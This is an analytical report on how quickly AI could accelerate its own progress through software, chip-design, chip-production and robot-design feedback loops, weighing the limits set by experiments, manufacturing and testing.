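Developers can avoid much of the delay by continuing to train an existing model. Kaplan compares scores on Anthropic's capability index with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning and other later training can therefore add a lot of capability without a better pretrained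 model, though nobody knows how much they can add before a new one is necessary.

Better algorithms also shorten training. A tenfold gain in efficiency would let a company repeat a three-month run in nine days, but the new model would be no more capable than the old one. The company could instead train for about a month and get a model with three times the effective compute. Because shorter runs produce smaller improvements, retraining still slows the fastest scenarios.

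### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly quantified the whole loop, measuring capability in points on Epoch AI's index, where one more point takes about 15% more effective compute. They assumed that r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Under that assumption, gaining a point through better algorithms takes about 15% more research. The loop sustains itself if the extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, which is enough to gain the next one.

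Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that, so the calculation uses a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think the return per point has been rising.

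An average over 16 points may not show such a rise. If AI had barely helped over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the return over those last eight would already have been above 15%.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The table shows how the threshold changes if algorithms have been improving faster than threefold a year and everything else stays the same.

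| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | About 10-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | Just over 4-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | About 3-fold |

The sixfold estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues would put the loop at about the threshold in the spring. But the table may exaggerate r, because some of the measured efficiency came from larger training runs and research effort has also grown faster recently. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

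The measurements published in November 2026 make a return above 9% more plausible. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Cotra inferred from this a roughly tenfold gain in research labour. Over 16 points, a tenfold gain would be about 15% per point, which matches the original threshold.

That comparison is too generous, because the threshold applies to all research effort, and labour is only part of it. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, ten times the labour raises research effort about 3.5-fold, or 8% per point of capability. The same correction reduces the spring estimate from 9% to about 5%. Anthropic's October models were presumably also more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lowers the return further. Faster progress therefore doesn't automatically strengthen the loop, because each productivity gain is divided by a larger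 gain in capability.

On these figures, the loop is stronger than it was in the spring but probably still below the threshold, unless algorithms have been improving much faster than threefold a year. Chan and colleagues likewise think that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are likely approaching it. To estimate this better, we would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute, which should help with part of this.

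### Accelerating only where a computer can check the answer

Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration could stay narrow, because the software loop depends only on AI's ability to improve algorithms. AI might improve very rapidly at mathematics and at writing software, including training code, while making slow progress at managing a factory or planning a clinical trial.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles in six months, then in three, then in six weeks. If each doubling made AI 20% more useful in other work, its usefulness there would accelerate too. But if other work increasingly depends on data AI can't generate, the three doublings might add only 20%, 10% and 5%. AI's usefulness in other work would then grow by a little over 3% a month throughout, even though the algorithms would be improving four times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

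A narrow acceleration could also fail to produce the discoveries that matter most for AI itself. Agents that optimise benchmark scores may find thousands of ways to make training cheaper without finding a method that lets models learn quickly in unfamiliar situations. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might come across such a method while trying to improve its score. A model that could learn from a few examples and keep learning while people used it would need much less data from the outside world, so the narrow acceleration could quickly become broad.

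## How far thinking can replace experiments and building time

The software loop may run short of compute, but its experiments run on computers. The case for the chip, robot and battery routes also depends on greater intelligence shortening physical work such as testing and construction.

Mathematics gives an idea of how fast research can move when it needs no physical work. One public table lists the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the table gained 192 records between January and 7 October 2026, in 80 of its 126 entries, but notes that the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. A single program can both propose such a network and check it. In a physical science, this cycle has to wait for experiments, because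 reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a way to think about this problem. For any task, Amodei asks in *Machines of Loving Grace*, how much does being smarter help, and how soon? He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from another pilot, and a laboratory may likewise have more good ideas than it can test. He imagines millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still hold it back:

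- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and materials react at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
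- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** For example, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

All of these limits except the laws of physics can loosen with time. An AI system could help design a bigger accelerator, or find a way to replace experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish.

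For biology, Amodei guesses that such AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up. His main evidence is that important discoveries often came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. That delay came from a lack of insight, which more intelligence could fix. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments and new instruments need a certain number of rounds to get right.

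*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches the same factor of ten by assuming that a tenth of scientific work is insight that has to come step by step. This assumption makes thinking the slow part, but a superintelligence would speed up the insight too, so the matching figure adds little support to Amodei's guess.

### What infinitely fast thinking would save

Suppose a project takes 100 days. People spend 70 of them thinking and 30 waiting for six experiments, which take five days each and run one after another. Thinking twice as fast cuts the project to 65 days, ten times as fast to 37, and a hundred times as fast to just under 31. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves the 30 days of waiting, so the project can become at most about 3.3 times as fast. Each further speed-up saves less time, and going from a hundredfold speed-up to an infinite one saves less than a day. Thorstad's objection about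 slow steps rests on the same arithmetic, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that the six experiments stay the same, but people planned them when thinking was slow and expensive. If thinking is fast, a different plan makes sense. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Plan for the experiments | Days of waiting | Speed-up with infinitely fast thinking |
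|---|---|---|
| Six in a row, five days each | 30 | 3.3 times |
| Three in a row, because existing data or simulations replace the other three | 15 | 6.7 times |
| The same three, all at once | 5 | 20 times |
| A one-day test instead of the five-day test | 1 | 100 times |

The new plan could take far more thought and still be worthwhile for a fast AI system. If reaching the third row took 700 days of human-speed thinking instead of 70, no human team would spend the 630 extra days to save 25 days of waiting. An AI system that thinks 1,000 times as fast would do that thinking in less than 17 hours and finish the whole project in under six days.

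How much better planning can speed up a project depends on what the waiting consists of. If 20 of the 30 days of waiting are a single endurance test with no quicker substitute, the project can become at most five times as fast, however well someone plans the rest. Similarly, construction planners can order parts early and prepare several sections of a building at once, but the foundations still have to come before the walls.

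Choosing the right experiments matters because testing every option is usually impossible. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate of about 10^33 possible drug-like molecules. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 30 million billion years. The paper also points out that if physical tests were fast and cheap, trial and error would often be enough and intelligence would add much less. Slow experiments therefore limit a superintelligence, but they also make its judgement about what to test more valuable.

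### Which waits have shrunk so far

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews reported speed-ups and concludes that future AI might make cognitive tasks up to 100 times as fast and physical tasks up to 25 times as fast. At those speeds, the 100-day project would take about two days.

That would be too optimistic for a chain of dependent experiments, because some of the physical figures measure how much a laboratory gets done rather than how soon each result arrives. One automated chemistry system in the review ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time, which was about 40 times as fast as by hand. If every batch was full, that is 43 batches of about four and a half hours each. An experiment by hand took half a day, so the reactions themselves were hardly faster. Most of the gain came from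 running samples side by side, day and night, which doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last.

Other waits were avoidable. An automated materials laboratory reportedly cut sintering, the heating that fuses a powder into a solid, from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. A protein-engineering project took six months, partly because of shipping delays, and its researchers thought continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks. Even so, the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments.

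### Protein structures and clinical trials

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape often meant growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them, which could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than anyone could have measured.

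AlphaFold's success depended on data as much as on intelligence. Amodei presents it as a success for intelligence, since it did better than decades of carefully designed physics models. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. Without it, someone would have had to do much of the laboratory work first.

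Simulation depends on measurement in the same way. DeBardeleben says a good simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them, but only real-world data can show where its predictions hold. Poor substitutes for real data can also mislead. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed directions that expert reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. Two papers are a tiny sample, and better models may be more careful.

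Clinical trials are much harder to replace. AI may help find suitable patients sooner by searching health records, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes. But a trial that tests whether a drug keeps more people alive after five years can't finish until five years after the last patient joins. Recruiting ten times as many patients and following them for six months would reveal very little about survival at five years.

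But better drugs would shorten many trials. Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and distinguishing that from chance takes a huge trial. As a rule, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

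The vaccine trials also produced results quickly, because many people are exposed to the virus within weeks in a pandemic. Manufacturers started production before the trials had finished, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. Makers of a drug against ageing could also start production early, but they could not get trial results as quickly, because ageing takes decades.

A reliable biological marker of ageing would get around this if a blood test could show within months whether a drug was working. Researchers could check the marker against stored samples from people whose later health they already know. As with protein structures, the slow measurements would already have been made. But a drug might improve the marker without slowing ageing, and only a long trial could rule that out completely. Battery ageing tests have the same problem.

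### How many experiments would a superintelligence need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, they accept that minds thinking a thousand times as fast would not invent things a thousand times as fast. But they think most people underestimate how often thought can replace a test. A superintelligence could notice that old observations already contain the answer. It could combine many tests into one and untangle the results afterwards. It could also design a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, so that it doesn't need to test them first.

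People already think more and test less when tests are expensive. Software engineers test constantly because a failed test costs almost nothing, while engineers who build space probes think for much longer and fit as many experiments as possible into each probe. So thinking can replace some experiments, though we can't tell from this comparison how many.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. They say that astronomers took eight years to test it on new data, by measuring how far the sun bent starlight during the 1919 solar eclipse. They argue that the wait delayed nothing, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

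In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the prediction in 1915 by completing his theory, without any eclipse data. This supports the claim that thinking can replace an experiment, but anyone who had trusted the best available reasoning in 1911 would have been wrong by a factor of two. Einstein could check his theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had tracked the planet for generations. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a current type of model, trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, could work out general relativity.

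Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. The project shows that a slow process can become much faster once people work on the bottleneck. But inventing those methods took most of the project's thirteen years, and a superintelligence would have to shorten that stage too.

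*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) gives a more general reason to expect room for improvement. It argues that companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If the speed of experiments were already the limit on research, hiring more scientists wouldn't help. This is a good argument that some waits can still shrink, but it doesn't show that they can shrink a thousandfold. Once thinking cost almost nothing, companies might well find that nature is too slow.

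### Testing and adoption in the real world

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside world to limit how fast AI advances. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data. AlphaZero needed only hours because it played against itself inside a computer, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each expansion onto public roads had to be safe before the next could begin. They add that much practical knowledge is unwritten and exists only inside organisations, and that society won't allow rapid experiments on people.

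The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. That would mean the two decades reflect how much data the AI systems of the time needed, and later systems could need less.

The reply is convincing about learning a skill, but proving that a machine is reliable is a different task. To be 95% confident that a part fails less than once in 10,000 hours of use, engineers need about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. However intelligently the part is designed, they need that many hours unless they can rely on other evidence. They can test 1,000 parts at once and finish in 30 hours, but a 30-hour test of new parts can't show whether they will wear out in their third year. To find that out sooner, engineers need a way to speed up the wear and evidence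 that fast wear resembles slow wear.

How much testing a product needs also depends on how much harm a failure could do. A company can try a new robot hand in its own warehouse and replace it when it breaks, whereas a car that fails on a public road may kill someone. Much of the hardware behind AI is closer to the robot hand, so it will probably need less testing than self-driving cars have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other concern is adoption. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity, because factories first had to change their layout and how they organised work. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) also expects slower progress than Amodei does, because it sees human imperfections and legal constraints as tighter limits than he does. In a later guide to their view, Narayanan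 and Kapoor argue that AI can't remove such outside limits by improving its own design, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Slow adoption of AI across the economy would delay most of its benefits, but the hardware loops need far fewer organizations to adopt it. Chipmakers, equipment suppliers, robot manufacturers and power companies would have to change how they work, but hospitals and law firms would not. A company building a new factory can also design it around AI from the start, though it still has to get permits and wait for construction.

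## Designing and making better chips

Chip design is the hardware work most like software, because almost everything before manufacturing happens on a computer. AI can therefore take it over long before capable robots exist, but a factory still has to make the chips.

### From specification to working chip

Engineers first choose the chip's architecture, which sets what the chip calculates, how much memory it has and how data moves between its parts. They then write the logic in code that resembles a computer program and verify it, mostly by simulation. Software turns the code into a layout, a map of every component and wire. The engineers send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called "tape-out". The manufacturer makes a set of masks (stencils for light) and uses them to print the circuits onto silicon, layer by layer.

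Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, say a chip usually takes 18 to 36 months to reach tape-out, requires teams of hundreds of people and costs more than $400 million. The design stages overlap because a wire that turns out too long can force a change in the logic. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites a 2021 industry figure for how long a chip spends in the factory.

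| Stage | Usual time | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic, verification and layout | 18 to 36 months in total | Writes and tests logic, looks for bugs, places components, and sometimes chooses the architecture |
| Fabrication | 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips | Helps somewhat with running the factory |
| Testing and programming the first chips | Several months | Writes the low-level programs that run on the chip |
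| Volume production and installation | Often a year or more | Little |

Mistakes in chip design cost far more than mistakes in software. One set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs over $30 million, and fixing a serious bug in the silicon can require new masks and another fabrication run. In a 2024 survey cited by Wang, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured. An AI system that catches a serious bug before manufacturing saves three to five months of fabrication, which may be worth more than writing the logic faster.

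The companies that sell chip-design software now offer AI agents for much of this work. Synopsys planned to make its Autopilot platform, which has seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys reports reaching validated logic up to 50 times as fast in one demonstration. Wang warns that such figures cover selected tasks and don't measure how much sooner a whole chip is ready.

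### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

The best-known early case is AlphaChip, a Google program that decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. It places them on a grid one at a time, then scores the whole layout by its estimated wire length and by how crowded the components and wiring are. It uses these scores to improve through reinforcement learning. In 2021 its developers reported in *Nature* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than human experts' layouts.

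Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its own AI chip, the TPU. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), written by three people who worked on AlphaChip, lists 10 of these layouts in one TPU generation, then 15 in another and 25 in a third.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues dispute that AlphaChip beats older methods such as simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and accepts fewer harmful changes over time. Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics' first test had severely handicapped AlphaChip because the critics had not trained it on other chips beforehand, had given it a twentieth as many processes for gathering experience, had stopped training too early and had used outdated chip technologies. When laying out one processor, AlphaChip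 needed 48 hours without prior training to approach the result it could reach in six hours with it.

Cheng and colleagues addressed most of these objections in their updated study. They started from the trained model that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and added tests in newer technology. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computation.

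Google's commercial use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are high quality, since Google is unlikely to risk a multibillion-dollar chip programme to defend a paper. But this doesn't show that another method would have done worse on the same chips. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip beat two commercial tools in a blind internal test, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1 with some ties, but licences prohibit publishing such comparisons. The critics' public tests are easier to check, but they don't use Google's own TPU designs. *DiversePlace* (2026), which proposes a newer reinforcement-learning method, describes early reinforcement-learning methods as slow and often weak at handling large designs. Even if AlphaChip were clearly better than other methods, it would improve only one step of the design process.

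### AlphaEvolve's three kinds of gain

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, works on a wider range of problems. Language models propose changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. The method works only for problems where a computer can score the results, which is true of much of computing infrastructure.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google then planned to include in a future TPU. Google could benefit from the scheduling rule as soon as it was installed, but not from the circuit change until the new chip was made.

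At Google's scale, 0.7% is a great many chips, but it adds little to AI progress. If effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it rises by 0.7% in roughly a day. A system like AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding gains of this size to change the pace of AI progress.

### Simulated designs and working silicon in 2026

AI systems can now design entire processors, but most of the results so far come from simulations or FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can rewire to test a design without manufacturing it. A simulation shows how the design behaves only in the cases someone has run. An FPGA can run real programs, but its speed and power use differ from those of a chip built for the design, and it can't reveal manufacturing faults.

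In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an AI agent turned a 219-word specification into the finished layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor performed about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, the same team reported that a new version of the agent could handle tasks 80 times larger. The new version spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for language models and laid it out for an FPGA. The agent found in its own tests that one circuit calculated exponentials too inaccurately, and replaced it. But because few servers were available, the agent could simulate a complete language model only on very short inputs.

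In August, an AI system built by the startup Architect Labs designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, working from a specification written by two people. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, but *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that an AI-designed processor called Frostbite reached 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor core. The ratio fell to 3.83 on the 15 tests whose programs AI had not tuned. Both figures come from tests before manufacture.

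The strongest evidence from a physical chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run trained models. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in June, samples were already running models in the laboratory at the planned speed and power. In August, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips on three models.

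Shan, Xie and Nanos, who wrote *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the figures. They consider NVIDIA's Blackwell chips the wrong comparison because the newer Rubin chips were already starting to ship. Jalapeño also produced more output per megawatt than the best published Rubin results, but only on fairly easy workloads.

People led the Jalapeño project, and it is hard to say how much AI contributed. OpenAI says AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring, which is still very fast. They also credit the team's skill and the money spent. After the June announcement, Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI.

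The most specific figures are for two of the chip's main calculating blocks, which AI shrank by 8% and 10%. Those savings are too small to explain a lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times, so most of the lead must come from elsewhere, such as a design that moves less data. AI may have helped with that too, but OpenAI has not published how much.

AI's contribution to programming the chip is clearer. The team used an AI coding agent to get three unplanned models running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. This helps the feedback loop because a new chip is of little use until it has efficient programs.

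### Better chips and more chips

Davidson and colleagues separate two hardware loops from the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at chip designers such as NVIDIA, manufacturers such as TSMC and equipment makers such as ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of mining the materials, building the factories and running them. The table gives their rough estimates of the chance that each loop could accelerate on its own, ignoring obstacles such as regulation, and of how far it could go. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

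| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating on its own | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Changing factory processes and printing new chips: many months | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 5 with energy captured on Earth, and 9 more with all the sun's energy |

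Suppose a factory makes chips that provide a total of 100 units of compute each year. A chip design with twice the performance raises this to 200 with the same building and about the same amount of silicon. A second factory also raises it to 200, but it takes years to build and needs its own machines, workers and materials. Reaching 400 requires either another doubling of chip performance or two more factories. Designers can't keep doubling performance forever, but builders can keep adding factories as long as there are enough materials and energy.

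Jalapeño and Rubin use the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing technology, so they compete largely on design. Some better designs also need new factory equipment. Printing smaller features, for example, can require new machines from ASML, which must be built and installed before production begins. Improving much of chip technology therefore takes longer than a design change that takes effect within months, but less time than building a new factory.

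The estimate of 65% for chip technology is based on the industry's long record. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. The ratio is similar in the Moore's law figures, where the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Both ratios are well above the threshold of one.

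But hardware research also requires laboratories, test wafers and expensive machines. If thinking accounted for only a fifth of the effect, doubling the amount of thinking would only double performance, and the acceleration would disappear. Nobody has measured thinking's share well, so the 65% figure is an informed guess.

### What a slow cycle does to the yearly gain

Suppose each generation of chips is twice as efficient as the last, and work on the next generation can start only once the current one is running AI research. The yearly efficiency gain then depends only on how long it takes to design, make and install each generation.

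| Length of one cycle | Yearly gain | Gain after six years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 100% | 64-fold |
| Two years | 41% | 8-fold |
| Three years | 26% | 4-fold |

Jalapeño's design took nine months and ended in November 2025, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the production only in late 2027, about two years later. OpenAI planned to install the first chips by the end of 2026, and in December was still negotiating over a data centre for about 300 megawatts of them, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*.

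That makes the cycle from initial design to volume production about 33 months long. If every cycle took that long and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise by 29% a year. Reducing the design time to zero would shorten the cycle to 24 months and raise the yearly gain to only 41%. A one-year cycle would therefore also require much faster production and installation. An established supplier can already move faster than OpenAI did with its first chip. Nvidia's Rubin systems began shipping about ten months after tape-out, though volume production takes longer.

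Companies also overlap chip generations. OpenAI was well into its second design before it installed its first chip. If a company starts a new design every year and each takes three years to reach its data centres, its chips still improve every year. But the first chip can't help design the next two, because work on them began before it arrived. Overlap speeds up progress without shortening this feedback loop. It also costs more, since several teams have to work at once.

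Old chips dilute the gain further. If the stock of chips doubles every twelve months, 100 units of compute grow to 200 after a year of making the old design. Making the same number of chips with a design twice as good would bring the total to 300 units, which is only 50% more.

### How much better chips could get

Davidson and colleagues think chips could become about 100 times as efficient with the current type of technology, and about a million times as efficient if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

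The improved version of Jalapeño allows a rough check. It is meant to perform 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 5 × 10^−14 joules per operation. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature, about 18 million times less. But one operation erases many bits. If it erases 100, such chips could become at most about 180,000 times as efficient, short of a million. Reversible computing might avoid this limit by not erasing information, but nobody has built a practical AI chip that works this way.

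A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings. At one doubling per cycle, it would take about 20 years with a one-year cycle and 60 with a three-year cycle. The hundredfold gain would take about seven years with the shorter cycle and 20 with the longer one. For the first decade or two, the length of the cycle therefore matters much more than Landauer's limit, though engineers could reach the limits of current technology sooner.

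### Scarce machines, few suppliers and slow factories

Critics of a fast hardware loop point to how few companies can make advanced chips. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features, and TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. OpenAI needed TSMC to manufacture its Jalapeño chip, Broadcom to help turn the design into silicon, and a memory maker to supply the fast memory. A superintelligent AI designing chips would have to use the same factories at first.

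Much of the knowledge is scarce too. Davidson and colleagues note that chip industry experts often pass it from master to apprentice and don't work at AI companies, which makes training data hard to collect. Hardware research also requires physical experiments, so automatic feedback is harder to get than in software. Chip suppliers could train or adapt AI systems on their own data, but only if they chose to. Because the industry is so concentrated, one company or government could delay the whole feedback loop.

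Davidson and colleagues reply that the fastest parts of the loop don't have to wait for the slowest. AI would first improve software and chip designs that existing factories can make, and that progress would help shorten the longer delays. They also think that chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress than slow work such as basic materials science. This is a good reason to expect early gains from existing factories. Later gains in chip technology would still depend partly on new machines, and in the meantime the wafer supply would limit the number of improved chips.

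Factories can also get more out of the machines they have. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis in which AI raised equipment throughput by 3–5% in selected applications. NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys have sped up some of the calculations for making masks by 40 to 60 times, though this doesn't make the printing machines faster. Factory owners could also switch production from phone chips to AI chips, but only until there was no phone chip production left to switch.

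Making more chips also requires more factories. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. AI could improve the planning and find faster construction methods, and a company could order machines before the building was ready. But ASML and its suppliers of lenses, lasers and precision parts would also have to expand. They would all need new workshops and, unless robots could do the work, more people with rare skills.

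## Designing robots that build robots

New chip factories need builders, electricians and machine operators, and robots might one day do that work. A robot has a body, which includes its motors and sensors, and a controller, the program that directs the motors. One can be far better than the other. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in China, a robot ran 100 metres two tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Taylor (2026) reports in *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* that it then sprinted into a padded wall because nobody had programmed it to stop.

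### How AI designs a robot

In automatic design, a program proposes a robot body, simulates how it moves, scores the result (by the distance it walks, for example) and revises the design. The program repeats these steps until the score is good enough, and then people build the robot and test it.

The loop is slow because the body and the controller depend on each other. If a designer lengthens a humanoid's thighs, its centre of mass moves, and a controller that kept the old body upright may tip the new one over. The program therefore has to train a controller for each new body before it can score that body fairly. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers use the experience from each body and controller to improve the next pair, and eventually the design method too. The paper acknowledges that most developers have good reasons to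 keep the body fixed. A standard body lets them share training data, reuse controllers and manufacture in bulk.

Early design programs imitated evolution by changing robot bodies at random and keeping the best ones, which could require simulating thousands or even millions of robots. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, instead used a simulator that could work backwards from a robot's speed to calculate which changes to each part of its body would make it faster. They started with a soft block that hardly moved, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. After nine revisions, it had legs and walked half its own length per second. The process took less than 30 seconds on a laptop.

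They repeated this from 99 other random starting points, and the average final speed was 0.45 body lengths per second. The average was 0.31 when the program could change only the shape, and 0.08 when it could change only the muscles. They then cast the first design in silicone, with air-filled bladders as muscles, and it walked. But they had to coat the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator, and they warn that the method may not carry over to metal parts and rotary motors.

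In the same year, language models took over part of the work on controllers. A controller often learns from a reward function, a piece of code that awards points for good behaviour. Experts usually write these functions by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions at a time, trained a simulated robot with each, and gave GPT-4 a summary of the results so that it could improve the best function. After five rounds, the AI-written functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had a language model revise the robot's body and the reward function together. The resulting designs beat human designs on eight tasks.

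Another way to speed up the loop is to train one controller that can drive almost any body. Strgar and Kriegman (2025), in *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, trained such a controller on more than ten million simulated bodies. Their program could then test a new body immediately, though the robots existed only in simulation. They write that the field has made "surprisingly little tangible progress" in three decades despite exponentially faster computers, and they blame this partly on the need to train a controller for every body.

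*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes outdoor tests of automatically designed robots. The building block is a ball containing a motor, a battery and a small computer, with a rod on either side. Two blocks can join in 435 ways, and five can form hundreds of billions of bodies. An algorithm searched these bodies in simulation, and the team bolted together three of the best. The robots walked over gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training. But people still had to design the block, which was probably the harder engineering problem, and assemble the robots.

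### Why designs fail outside the simulator

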